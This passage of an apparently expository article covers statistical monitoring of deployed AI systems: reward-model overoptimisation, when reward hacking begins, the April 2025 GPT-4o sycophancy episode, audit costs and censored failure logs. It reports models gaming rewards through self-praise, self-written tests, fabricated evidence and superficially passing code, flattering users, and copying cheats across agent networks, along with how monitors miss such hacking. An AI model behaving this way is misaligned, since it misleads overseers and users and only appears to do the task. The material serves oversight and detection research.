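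For reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to raise its score, the curve was d(a − b log d). This curve declines more gradually than the one for best-of-n, with quality returning to zero at 2.7 times the distance of the peak rather than twice.

### A turning point, not a jump

On the best-of-n curve, the slope falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the peak (d = 5) and −1 at d = 10. Quality never jumps, so a model with constant levels and a sudden shift fits the curve badly. Average quality is 1.67 both before and after the peak, so a jump placed there would have size zero. The best-fitting single jump is at d = 1.5 or d = 8.5, far from the peak, and explains 31% of the variation in quality. Two straight lines that meet at the peak explain 94%.

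A change of slope is therefore the better model. For the rate of disagreement with independent labels, the simplest version is

θ(d) = θ₀ up to τ, and θ₀ + γ(d − τ) after it,

where τ is now the point at which accuracy starts to fall and γ is how fast it falls. The analyst can estimate τ as before. Accuracy will probably start to fall before quality does, since the table already shows a gap at d = 2.5, where quality is still rising. If so, a rising disagreement rate gives some warning.

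Within a run, training steps are a better measure of time for this curve than calendar time, because d grows only while training continues. Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. This relationship holds only without a penalty on divergence. Developers often add one, and in these experiments it affected quality in much the same way as stopping training early.

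Users get a new model only when the developer releases it, so they see quality change in steps. If a version at d = 8 replaces one at d = 4, quality drops at once from 2.4 to 1.6. A step therefore suits the record of what users received better than the change of slope that suits the training record.

### How general is the curve?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

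The height of the peak depends only weakly on how many comparisons the reward model learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain in quality that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model in place of people, the predicted form explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fit almost as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

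The theory also implies that the safe amount of divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. An operator could use this to estimate roughly where accuracy is likely to start falling, and use that estimate as a prior for τ.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons reduced overoptimisation with each round, but that improvements began to level off after three rounds. Each retraining is a known change-point, after which the old accuracy figure no longer applies.

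Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid the cost of new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers resemble the current model's. In a summarisation task, the trained model's win rate against reference summaries was 74%, compared with 63% for the standard method. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the reweighting, because the method also measures the divergence penalty from a more recent model. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%.

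A reward model's accuracy does not always decay. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's estimated probability that an answer was correct as the reward, and compared it with an answer key for all 25,600 answers produced in a training run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct, and the gap did not widen. An operator would want this kind of record, although 100 steps may be too few for decay to appear.

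### When does reward hacking begin?

Reward hacking means exploiting a fault in the reward to score well without doing the task. Some evidence suggests that it can begin abruptly. In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt reported "phase transitions" in several simulated environments, where an agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and its true reward dropped sharply past a certain level of capability. They plotted these changes against measures of capability such as model size, so the changes need not appear as jumps during a single training run.

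Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, identified when reward hacking began within training runs. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on scores from an AI judge, and added a bonus whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as praise for itself. They recorded the score with and without the bonus, and defined onset as the first step at which both the gap between these scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. They repeated the calculation with 12 pairs of thresholds. Six of the eight combinations of task and feature led to hacking.

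| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Most common onset (training step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 91 | 91–95 |
| Following instructions | Specific words | 116 | 115–161 |
| Following instructions | A particular format | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 |
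| Following instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 |

Four of the six onsets came after step 100, so a stable gap over 100 steps is only modest reassurance. The ranges also show that no single shape fits every run. A jump would describe self-praise on health questions fairly well, since all 12 threshold pairs placed its onset within a seven-step range. A change of slope would better suit the format shortcut, whose use took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

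Hacking started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then reinforces the feature as it improves the answers. If they are right, the most easily exploited faults are also the hardest to notice at first.

They also tested whether AI systems could find when the hacking began from the training log, without seeing the hidden bonus. An agent that compared early and late answers and then narrowed down the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged the log one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs and were off by an average of 72 steps in the other three. Seeing the reward score as well did not help these monitors, even though they were looking for hacking, and their average error was then 100 steps. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison does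 not measure false alarms. The agent also searched finished logs, which is easier than detecting hacking during training.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) comes closer to survival analysis. It treats each training run as a unit and defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the model's answers are hacks. Its 325 runs trained models on coding problems with a known loophole. In one version, the model could write its own tests and pass those instead of the real ones. Runs with identical settings had different onsets, and a higher initial rate of hacking did not reliably lead to an earlier onset. Generating more answers per problem tended to make onset earlier, probably because a rare exploit then turns up sooner.

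Deng and colleagues' simulator learned from ten runs of a small model and predicted the median onset for a larger one under eight new training set-ups. Its average error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimating the median from five real runs of the same set-up. For runs that never reached the threshold, they recorded the final step as the onset instead of treating the runs as right-censored, as a survival analyst would. This makes the safest set-ups look less safe than they are.

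A threshold of one half also marks when hacking becomes dominant, not when it starts. If the odds of hacking grow by 20% at every step from an initial rate of 0.1%, the rate passes 1% after 13 steps and 50% after 38. An operator who checked the rate only every 50 steps would see a jump, even though the growth was smooth.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

A reward signal also went wrong in a product used by millions of people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. Training for the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

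| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 24 to 25 | OpenAI rolled out the update |
| April 27 | The problem became clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| April 28 | OpenAI began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

For users, the change was close to a step. The new behaviour increased over two days and was reversed within a week. As with the Anthropic faults, a model that projected the new behaviour forward from April 26 would have been wrong by April 29.

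The checks made before release are more troubling for anyone planning an audit, because OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update. If an auditor had used thumbs-up ratings as the independent labels, the reward signal would have appeared to work, because the ratings were part of the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. An audit needs judges who apply a different standard from the one in the reward, and some of them should look at more than one reply at a time.

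### What does an audit cost?

Suppose a developer starts a new audit after each release. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, and the audit tests whether the reward model's agreement with them has fallen from 75% to 70%. If the developer accepts one false alarm per 1,000 audits, the delay formula used for live detection implies that detecting the drop takes an average of log(1,000)/0.0064, or about 1,080 comparisons. At three minutes per comparison, the reviewers would need about 54 hours.

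| Agreement falls from 75% to | Average comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 280 |
| 70% | 1,080 |
| 72.5% | 4,230 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many labeled pairs. Reviewers would have had to label about 540 pairs a day to detect a five-point fall within the two days OpenAI spent watching its update. The audit also needs a reliable estimate of the model's initial accuracy, and measuring an accuracy of 75% to within two percentage points takes about 1,800 labeled pairs.

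A continuous monitor that allows one false alarm per 1,000 comparisons, instead of per 1,000 audits, would need only about 210 comparisons to detect the same fall. But at 200 comparisons a week, it would raise a false alarm about every five weeks.

Signals that take less work to collect can help direct the reviewers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement between different automatic checkers, and answers with unusually high rewards but little independent support. Reviewers who look at those answers first will find exploits sooner. They should still estimate accuracy from a random sample, because a sample of suspicious answers will overstate the failure rate.

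### Has the reward model changed, or the answers?

A reward model's accuracy can fall even if it ranks easy and hard pairs as well as before. Suppose it ranks 90% of easy pairs and 52.5% of hard pairs correctly. If 60% of pairs are easy, its accuracy is 75%. If the language model then improves until clearly bad answers are rare, so that only 47% of pairs are easy, the reward model's accuracy falls to about 70%.

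Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found an extreme case with a checker meant to score whether answers to mathematics problems used the required format. They audited it on whether the whole answer was correct, measuring the probability that it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. After the language model learned the format, this probability fell from 0.92 to 0.51, about the level of guessing. When correct answers were compared only with answers in the wrong format, it was still 0.995, but wrong-format answers had become rare because the share of incorrect answers with the right format had risen from 16% to 96%.

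Retraining the checker in response can make it worse, because the new data contain few examples of the fault it is meant to catch. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend keeping such examples in both the audit and the training data. For a reward model, an operator could report accuracy separately for easy and hard pairs, or keep the mix of the two fixed.

### When the labels are wrong or change

All these costs treat agreement with reviewers as the target. If reviewers make mistakes, a fall in true accuracy produces a smaller fall in agreement. With true accuracy A and labels that are wrong at random with probability e,

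agreement = e + A(1 − 2e).

If 15% of labels are wrong, a fall in the reward model's accuracy from 75% to 70% lowers its agreement with the labels only from 67.5% to 64%, and detecting the fall takes about 2,520 labelled pairs. Having three people label each pair and using the majority label would cut the number of pairs to about 1,490 but raise the number of labels to about 4,460. Labelling more pairs once each is therefore cheaper, provided the labelling mistakes are independent.

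Label noise does less harm in training than in the audit. Aouad and colleagues' curve still fitted well when 33.6% of the labels were flipped, because a reward model can average over hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Random errors at that rate would increase the number of comparisons the audit needs to about 12,500.

A change in the reviewers' error rate is harder to deal with than a constant error rate. If it rises from 15% to 22%, perhaps because new staff have joined, agreement falls from 67.5% to 64%, just as it would if the reward model's accuracy had dropped to 70%. To tell these causes apart, the operator can have reviewers regularly re-label a fixed set of old pairs, much as Li did with AI graders, while the reward model's weights stay the same.

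That check cannot reveal mistakes that reviewers make consistently. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses a 2024 experiment in which training on human preferences made a model's answers look much better to people while the answers' correctness stalled or declined. The model had learned to fabricate evidence and to write code that passed superficial checks. A reward model that rewards such answers will agree with reviewers who are fooled by them, so the disagreement rate will stay flat. Where an answer can be checked against facts or by running the code, some of the audit labels should come from those checks.

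## When does censoring mislead the model?

A change-point model assumes that censored units, which leave observation before they fail, have the same chance of failing afterwards as comparable units that stay. Units are comparable if they are alike in everything the model includes, such as version or type of customer. When the assumption is false, statisticians call the censoring informative, and the estimated failure rates can be wrong no matter how much data the operator collects.

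The accuracy results from medicine are little reassurance here, because no patient in Cooney and White's simulations left before the data cut-off. All the censoring came from the end of the study.

### Why AI systems leave observation

Operators roll back installations that look bad. If they act only on recorded failures, an analyst can add those failures to the model and compare each installation with others that had the same history. But if a support engineer rolls one back because of an impression nobody logged, the remaining installations look more reliable for a reason the analyst cannot see.

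Users also leave after poor answers. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes the same problem in clinics, where patients whose treatment works badly may move to another hospital and disappear from the study. Departures can also bias the estimate in the other direction. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* notes that some patients drop out because they have recovered. A customer may likewise end a trial because the assistant worked well enough to justify buying the full product.

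Even a planned end to logging can be informative when versions replace one another. *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* gives the example of kidney transplants, where recent patients tend to do better but have had less follow-up. Suppose a supplier switches to version 2 for all new installations six months after launching version 1, and version 2 fails half as often. After a year, the only installations older than six months run version 1. An analyst who pools the versions will see the hazard rise at an age of six months, although no installation got worse. Including version as a covariate removes this false change-point.

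### A fleet that seems to improve

Suppose an operator has 1,000 installations. Half are robust and fail at a rate of 0.02 per week. The other half are fragile and fail at a rate of 0.10 per week. The operator also withdraws fragile installations at a rate of 0.20 per week because their users complain, but cannot tell from the log which installations are fragile.

| Week | Fragile installations still running | Observed hazard | Hazard with no withdrawals | Estimated survival | True survival with no withdrawals |
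|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 112 | 0.036 | 0.052 | 79% | 76% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 68% | 59% |

By week 10 the observed hazard has fallen from 0.060 to 0.025, although no installation has improved. It would have fallen to 0.045 anyway because the weaker half of the installations fails early, as in Zhao's mixture of easy and hard tasks. That decline accurately describes the fleet as a whole, and without withdrawals the standard survival estimate would be correct. The further fall to 0.025 occurs because withdrawals remove fragile installations before they can fail, which raises the survival estimate from 59% to 68%.

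A change-point model would represent this gradual fall as a sudden drop. If the number of failures each week equals its expected value, the best-fitting single change comes after about week 4, when the hazard appears to drop from 0.050 to 0.031. The data are about 1,000 times as probable under that model as under a constant hazard. An operator who had released an update in week 4 would probably conclude that the update caused the drop. The model projects 41% survival to week 26, but the true figure without withdrawals is 33%.

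### Why the records cannot settle the matter

A fleet of 1,000 identical installations could produce the same records if each installation's hazard fell from 0.060 to 0.025 over ten weeks and the operator withdrew some at random. If the weekly withdrawal rate fell from 0.10 to about 0.011, the expected numbers of failures and withdrawals would match those of the first fleet in every week, but the 68% estimate would be correct for this fleet.

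Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that any pattern of failures and withdrawals can be reproduced exactly by a model in which the two are independent. A good fit is therefore not evidence of independence. More data does not help, because the result holds even when the analyst knows the observable pattern perfectly.

Tsiatis illustrates the possible error with two causes of death. The joint probability of escaping the first until time t₁ and the second until t₂ is

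exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − δt₁t₂),

where δ sets the strength of the dependence. If the first cause were the only one, 37% of individuals would survive to time 10. With δ = 0.02, an analyst who assumes independence would calculate 14%. The error has the opposite sign from the one in the fleet, because here the individuals removed early by one cause tend to be those who would have escaped the other for longer.

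### What weighting can repair

If the operator had recorded which installations were fragile, weighting could correct the estimate. The usual method, inverse probability of censoring weighting, gives more weight to units that stayed under observation despite being likely to leave. *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes the steps. The analyst uses recorded characteristics, including ones that change over time, to model each unit's chance of leaving in each period. The analyst then multiplies the unit's chances of staying through every period so far to get the probability that it is still under observation, and the weight is one divided by that probability.

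In the fleet, a fragile installation has an exp(−2) = 13.5% chance of avoiding withdrawal for ten weeks, so its weight is 7.4. The 25 that remain then represent 184, the number that would have been running without withdrawals. The weighted hazard is 0.045, and the survival estimate returns to 59%. In a fleet of 100, two or three fragile installations would represent 18, and a single failure among them could change the estimate considerably. Weighting would not work if the operator withdrew every fragile installation on the first day, because none would remain to represent the others.

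Weighting can correct the estimate only if the weights differ. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths, explains the method with 100 hospital patients, of whom 80 have gone home by day 30. Each of the 20 who remain receives a weight of 5, so that they represent all 100. Equal weights like these leave the estimated death rate unchanged, because they multiply deaths and patients equally. Weighting removes bias only if the analyst can tell which of the remaining patients resemble those who left.

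A small correction for censoring can mean either that there was little bias or that its cause wasn't recorded. In *Investigation of the efficacy of the short regimen for rifampicin-resistant TB*, the odds of being censored were higher for patients with one serious adverse event than for patients with none, by a factor of 4.1 on one treatment and 6.2 on the other. But weighting to correct for censoring changed the estimated treatment effect only slightly, and all the confidence intervals were wide.

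### Which question does the operator want answered?

Withdrawal is a competing event because an installation can no longer fail in service once the operator has withdrawn it. Competing-risk models estimate a separate rate for each way an installation can leave service. For example, Rodríguez (2001), in *Competing Risks*, separates women who stop using a contraceptive coil into those who stop because of pregnancy, expulsion of the device, removal for medical reasons and removal for personal reasons.

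For the fleet, such a model would correctly show that by week 10 about 25% of installations had failed, 32% had been withdrawn and 43% were still running. An operator planning how many support staff to hire needs these figures, provided the withdrawal policy stays the same. An operator deciding whether to stop withdrawing installations needs to know how many would fail without withdrawals, which is 41%. The standard estimate of 68% survival implies that 32% fail, which is too high for planning staff and too low for deciding whether to stop withdrawals.

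A competing-risk model cannot produce the 41% without a further assumption about the withdrawn installations. Some methods assume a particular copula, a formula for how failure and withdrawal times are related. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that recorded characteristics can also make it possible to recover the answer, but only in models of certain forms.

### How wide are the bounds?

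Without making any assumptions, an analyst can still calculate limits on the true share of failures by a given time. It is at least the share that the operator saw fail, and at most the share that either failed or left. Peterson published these limits in 1976, and *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom, 2025) starts from them. For the fleet at week 10, the limits are 25% and 57%, so survival lies between 43% and 75%. This range includes both the true value and the biased estimate.

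The operator can narrow the range by stating how often the withdrawn installations would have failed:

| Assumed weekly hazard after withdrawal | Survival at week 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 (they never fail) | 75% |
| 0.025 | 70% |
| 0.05 | 66% |
| 0.10 (the true value) | 59% |
| 0.20 | 52% |
| They fail at once | 43% |

Willems and colleagues describe the basic bounds as generally wide and uninformative. They obtain more useful bounds on the effects of recorded characteristics by combining the basic bounds across many kinds of unit, but this requires assuming how those characteristics relate to survival.

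Bounds can also show when a comparison between forecasts is unreliable. Komiyama and Matsuda (2026), in *Partial Identification of Survival Prediction Performance under Dependent Right Censoring*, calculated limits on the difference in average squared error between survival models. The data alone supported the ranking given by weighting in only one of three real datasets. That dataset covered mortgage prepayments and had few censored records. An operator choosing between two change-point models could face the same uncertainty if many installations leave early.

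Unlike medical researchers, AI operators can keep a withdrawn version running in the background, send it copies of current requests and grade its answers without showing them to users. This would replace the assumed hazard in the table with a measured one. This method works less well for long conversations, because users would have replied differently to the withdrawn version's answers.

### Gaps that look like censoring

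A unit is censored when it leaves observation before failing. Other gaps in a log need different corrections, and some can create a change-point even when no units are censored.

Some failures go unnoticed. If the retailer's assistant gives 500 bad answers a week and staff notice 40% of them, the log shows 200. A new button for reporting problems might raise the share to 60%, and the log would then show 300, the same rise that worried the retailer. Missing a constant share of failures lowers the estimated failure rate but doesn't change the date of a shift. A change in the share noticed looks the same in the log as a shift in the failure rate, but regular checks on a random sample of answers can distinguish them.

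Some failures go unnoticed by everyone who uses the system. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) monitored a system that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. The predicted risk fell as the age of a patient's last laboratory result rose from under two hours to over 22 hours, even for patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Bedside staff could not see this pattern, and the researchers found it only by analysing the log.

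When labels arrive late, a model can show a recent improvement that didn't happen. Suppose staff confirm half of all bad answers in the week they occur, another 30% a week later and the rest the week after that. If there are 200 bad answers every week, the counts so far for the latest three weeks will be 200, 160 and 100. The analyst can divide each count by the share normally confirmed by that point, or leave out the latest two weeks. Dividing works only while the delay stays the same. If staff fall behind, the corrected counts will be too low and the false improvement will reappear.

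Audits show only that a failure occurred between two dates, which statisticians call interval censoring. If an installation passes an audit in week 8 and fails one in week 12, it contributes S(8) − S(12) to the likelihood, the probability of failing between those weeks. An analyst who enters week 12 as the failure date will date such failures about two weeks too late on average. Auditing a quarter of the installations each week, instead of all of them every fourth week, gives more information about when a shift happened.

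Monitoring may also begin after deployment, so installations that failed earlier never enter the data. If the operator in the example had made no withdrawals and started monitoring in week 10, the first hazard in the log would be 0.045 instead of 0.060. The analyst should count exposure only from week 10, because counting the first ten weeks as failure-free operation would create a false change-point on the day monitoring began. Cooney and White's data format can handle this because it gives every row a start time and a stop time.

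### When an alert prevents the failure

Acting on a correct warning can remove the evidence that it was correct. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) discusses a hospital system that predicts septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts lead doctors to give antibiotics sooner. If the patient then recovers, nobody knows whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

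Suppose the system correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating without extra treatment, and treatment halves that risk. If doctors treat 50 of them, about 30 patients deteriorate. If doctors come to trust the alerts and treat 80, about 24 do. The predictions are as accurate as before, but when they are compared with outcomes, the system will appear to overstate the risk more than it did before.

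One response is to monitor only untreated patients, but they tend to have low predicted risk. Feng and colleagues show that this can still work if the monitor compares outcomes among patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds. Either the decision to treat depends only on the prediction and other recorded facts, or any remaining difference between treated and untreated patients stays constant over time. A constant difference distorts the estimated level of risk but cancels out in a test for change.

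In their simulations, detection got worse when these conditions weakened. When doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, a deterioration concentrated among high-risk patients took much longer to detect, since few such patients remained untreated. When doctors began relying more on an unrecorded risk factor at the moment the model deteriorated, the chance of detection fell by 30%. They also tested the method on a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia, using past records of 2,434 surgical patients. The alarm came in late 2020, after the monitoring statistic had started to rise in May. The hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs during the pandemic and was treating different kinds of patient, so the date alone was not enough to identify the cause.

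A follow-up paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compared several ways of monitoring a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect a change in risk that affected every patient, but was among the slowest in some other simulations. Assigning treatment partly at random removed the bias. It sped up detection when the change affected patients who received a follow-up appointment, but slowed detection when the change affected those who did not.

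The retailer would have the same problem if its assistant sent low-confidence answers to staff for correction before customers saw them. Those answers would never be recorded as failures, so a confidence score that worked well would seem to have flagged good answers. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a remedy called a hold-out set, in which some cases are handled as if the model had made no prediction. If mistakes were inexpensive to fix, the retailer could let a small random share of low-confidence answers reach customers uncorrected.

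*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a formula for the number of cases such a test needs to detect that predictions change outcomes. If a bad outcome follows one prediction 20% of the time and the other 15% of the time, the formula gives about 444 cases per group, but a test of that size would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about 900 cases per group. In medicine, withholding a useful warning from that many patients would rarely be acceptable.

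### What an operator must log

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

Noori and colleagues propose a standard log called MedLog, which creates a record for each call to a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields, including the model version, inputs, outputs, eventual outcome and user feedback. Staff can add outcomes later. MedLog records a call even if it fails, so counting the records gives the exposure as well as the failures. To save space, MedLog lets operators log risky calls more often than others. They would then need to record each call's chance of selection, or the estimated failure rate would be too high.

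The log also needs to show when the operator changes how the system is used. In Bern, 16.5% of alarms came within an hour of a patient's admission, when staff were already paying close attention, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms to doctors. An analyst counting the alarms that doctors received would find a change-point when the hospital did this, even though the model was the same.

MedLog's design has no obvious place for a withdrawal, because a system that the operator has withdrawn makes no more calls. An operator would need a second register, with one row for each installation or customer. Together, the two should contain the following:

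| Record | What it should include | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Every request or session, including those without a failure, and the date monitoring began | A busier week looks like a worse system |
| Version | The model, instructions, documents and tools in use at each call | Replacing a version looks like ageing |
| Withdrawal | The date, the reason and who decided | Removing weak installations looks like improvement |
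| Discovery of each failure | When it happened, when someone found it and whether the source was a complaint, an audit or an automatic check | Better reporting looks like more failures |

Whoever withdraws an installation should record the reason that day, while they still remember it. "Replaced" is too vague because it could mean a scheduled upgrade or a rollback after complaints, and only a rollback suggests that the installation was more likely to fail.

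## What happens when the conditions of use keep changing?

A failure rate can jump when the users change, even if the system stays the same. Suppose the retailer's assistant gets 1% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones wrong. When 10% of questions are hard, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If a new returns policy confuses customers and the hard share rises to 30%, the overall rate nearly doubles to 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10% = 3.7%, although the assistant answers each kind of question as well as before.

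A change-point model would correctly detect this rise, and the staff who correct bad answers would have more work. But going back to an older AI model would not help. The projection depends on what customers ask next. The rate would return to 1.9% if the confusion passed and reach 5.5% if half of all questions became hard.

### Separating the questions from the answers

Asking the assistant the same test questions every week removes the effect of changes in the mix of questions, but a fixed test set goes out of date. Suppose an update raises the error rate on hard questions from 10% to 15% and leaves the rate on easy questions at 1%. The overall error rate rises from 1.9% to 2.4% on a test set with 10% hard questions, but from 3.7% to 5.2% for customers, who now ask 30% hard questions. A test set written before the new returns policy also contains no questions about it.

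The retailer could instead estimate a separate failure rate for each kind of question, which would show where the assistant got worse, but this requires more data. If 10 of the 100 answers graded each week are to hard questions, measuring a 10% error rate to within three percentage points takes about 38 weeks. Staff can grade more of the hard questions, as long as they weight the results to match real traffic. Separate rates can also miss changes within a category, such as hard questions getting harder. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method that searches for the subgroups on which a model's performance fell. An expert must first set the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall worth reporting.

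Reweighting makes the recent sample resemble the old mix of questions. Each easy answer counts 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 times and each hard one 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 times, which brings the failure rate from 3.7% back to 1.9%. This doesn't work for a kind of question that nobody asked before, so *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares behaviour only on inputs common to both periods and reports the effects of the changed mix separately.

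When the mix and the behaviour change together, the amount of the rise attributed to each depends on the order of the calculation. Suppose the share of hard questions rises to 30% and the error rate on them to 15%, which raises the overall rate from 1.9% to 5.2%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* changes the mix first, which attributes 1.8 points of the rise to the mix and 1.5 to behaviour. Changing the behaviour first attributes 2.8 points to the mix and 0.5 to behaviour. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because a higher error rate on hard questions adds more errors when there are more hard questions. A retailer that wants compensation from its supplier should agree on the order beforehand.

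Some of the rise may be unavoidable. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) simulated predictors derived from the true distribution after each shift, so no predictor with the same information could do better. These predictors' measured performance still changed with the population, because the task became easier or harder.

### One cause, thousands of failures

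An update that reaches every user at once can cause thousands of failures in a day. Those failures allow a precise estimate of the new failure rate, but they count as only one observation of how often updates go wrong. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which changes to the chatbot Grok's standing instructions affected users of the social network X. At the time, two were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. An analyst estimating the yearly rate of such incidents has a count of three, regardless of how many bad replies users saw, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 incidents per year.

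Smaller shared causes have the same effect on weekly counts. If the retailer's 200 bad answers a week are independent, the weekly count has a standard deviation of about 14. If they come from 20 independent faults that each produce ten bad answers, the standard deviation is about 45. A week with 250 bad answers is then 1.1 standard deviations above average instead of 3.5.

Failures can also spread from one AI agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents that worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour,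 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

That gap may overstate the effect of exposure, because an agent that cheats can pass the cheat to a neighbour and then has a cheating neighbour itself. But Vaid also found that exposure increased cheating in experiments that controlled what each agent saw. Adding one accepted cheat to a shared record raised cheating by GPT-4.1 from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, so the effect depends on the model.

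The spread of cheating between agents can produce a change-point even when every agent follows the same rule throughout. Suppose an agent cheats with probability 44% if any of its six neighbours cheated in the previous round and 2% otherwise. If one agent in 256 cheats at the start and neighbours are a random sample of the network, the share that cheats over the next five rounds is 3%, 9%, 20%, 33% and 40%, and it levels off at about 42%. A forecast that held the second-round rate constant would predict less than a quarter of that level.

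Projecting a constant cheating rate from a later measurement would also have failed in Vaid's networks, but there the projection would have been too high. None of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. On the first problem, warnings from honest agents limited the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

Because agents in a network influence one another, the true sample size is closer to the number of networks than to the number of agents. Cheating reached 34% in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbours were linked to each other. Even with thousands of agents, the experiment had little power to show whether that difference was real.

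### False change-points

Counts are overdispersed when they vary more than independent failures would. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so dividing the variance by the mean gives a quick check. *Poisson QMLE for change-point detection in general integer-valued time series models* (2020) analyses the number of trades per minute in one company's shares. The counts had a mean of 9.8 and a variance of 23.8, a ratio of 2.4. Pan and colleagues found a ratio of about 2 in Waymo's monthly disengagements.

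If the ratio is 2, a test for a change at a date chosen in advance has a false positive rate of about 17% instead of 5%, and a 95% interval for the failure rate should be 1.4 times as wide as the Poisson model makes it. In the retailer's ten-week record, a ratio of 2 would raise the p-value for a change after week 6 from 0.006 to 0.05, assuming staff had named that week beforehand. The ratio in that record is 1.04, but ten counts are too few to rule out a true ratio of 2.

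One remedy is to replace the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which has an extra parameter for the variation. *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure* (2020) does this for counts of terrorist incidents. Switching distributions doesn't solve the problem if bad weeks tend to follow bad weeks, because a standard negative binomial model still treats the weeks as independent. In simulations for *A General U-Statistic Framework for High-Dimensional Multiple Change-Point Analysis* (2026), stronger dependence over time made the paper's method find too many changes and date them less accurately. *Most recent changepoint detection in Panel data* (2016) suggests requiring more evidence before adding a change when the data are correlated over time.

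That correction can hide real changes. Fang and Siegmund (2020), in *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals*, found that a genuine shift makes neighbouring observations look correlated, and that allowing for this apparent correlation can seriously weaken a test. In the retailer's record, the correlation between one week and the next is +0.52 when measured around a single average, but −0.45 when measured around separate averages for weeks 1 to 6 and 7 to 10. Correcting for the first figure raises the p-value from 0.006 to about 0.12. Ten weeks of data are too few to tell whether the rate shifted or bad weeks simply cluster. A long stretch in which neither the system nor the questions changed would give a better estimate of the correlation.

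### Slow drift that looks like steps

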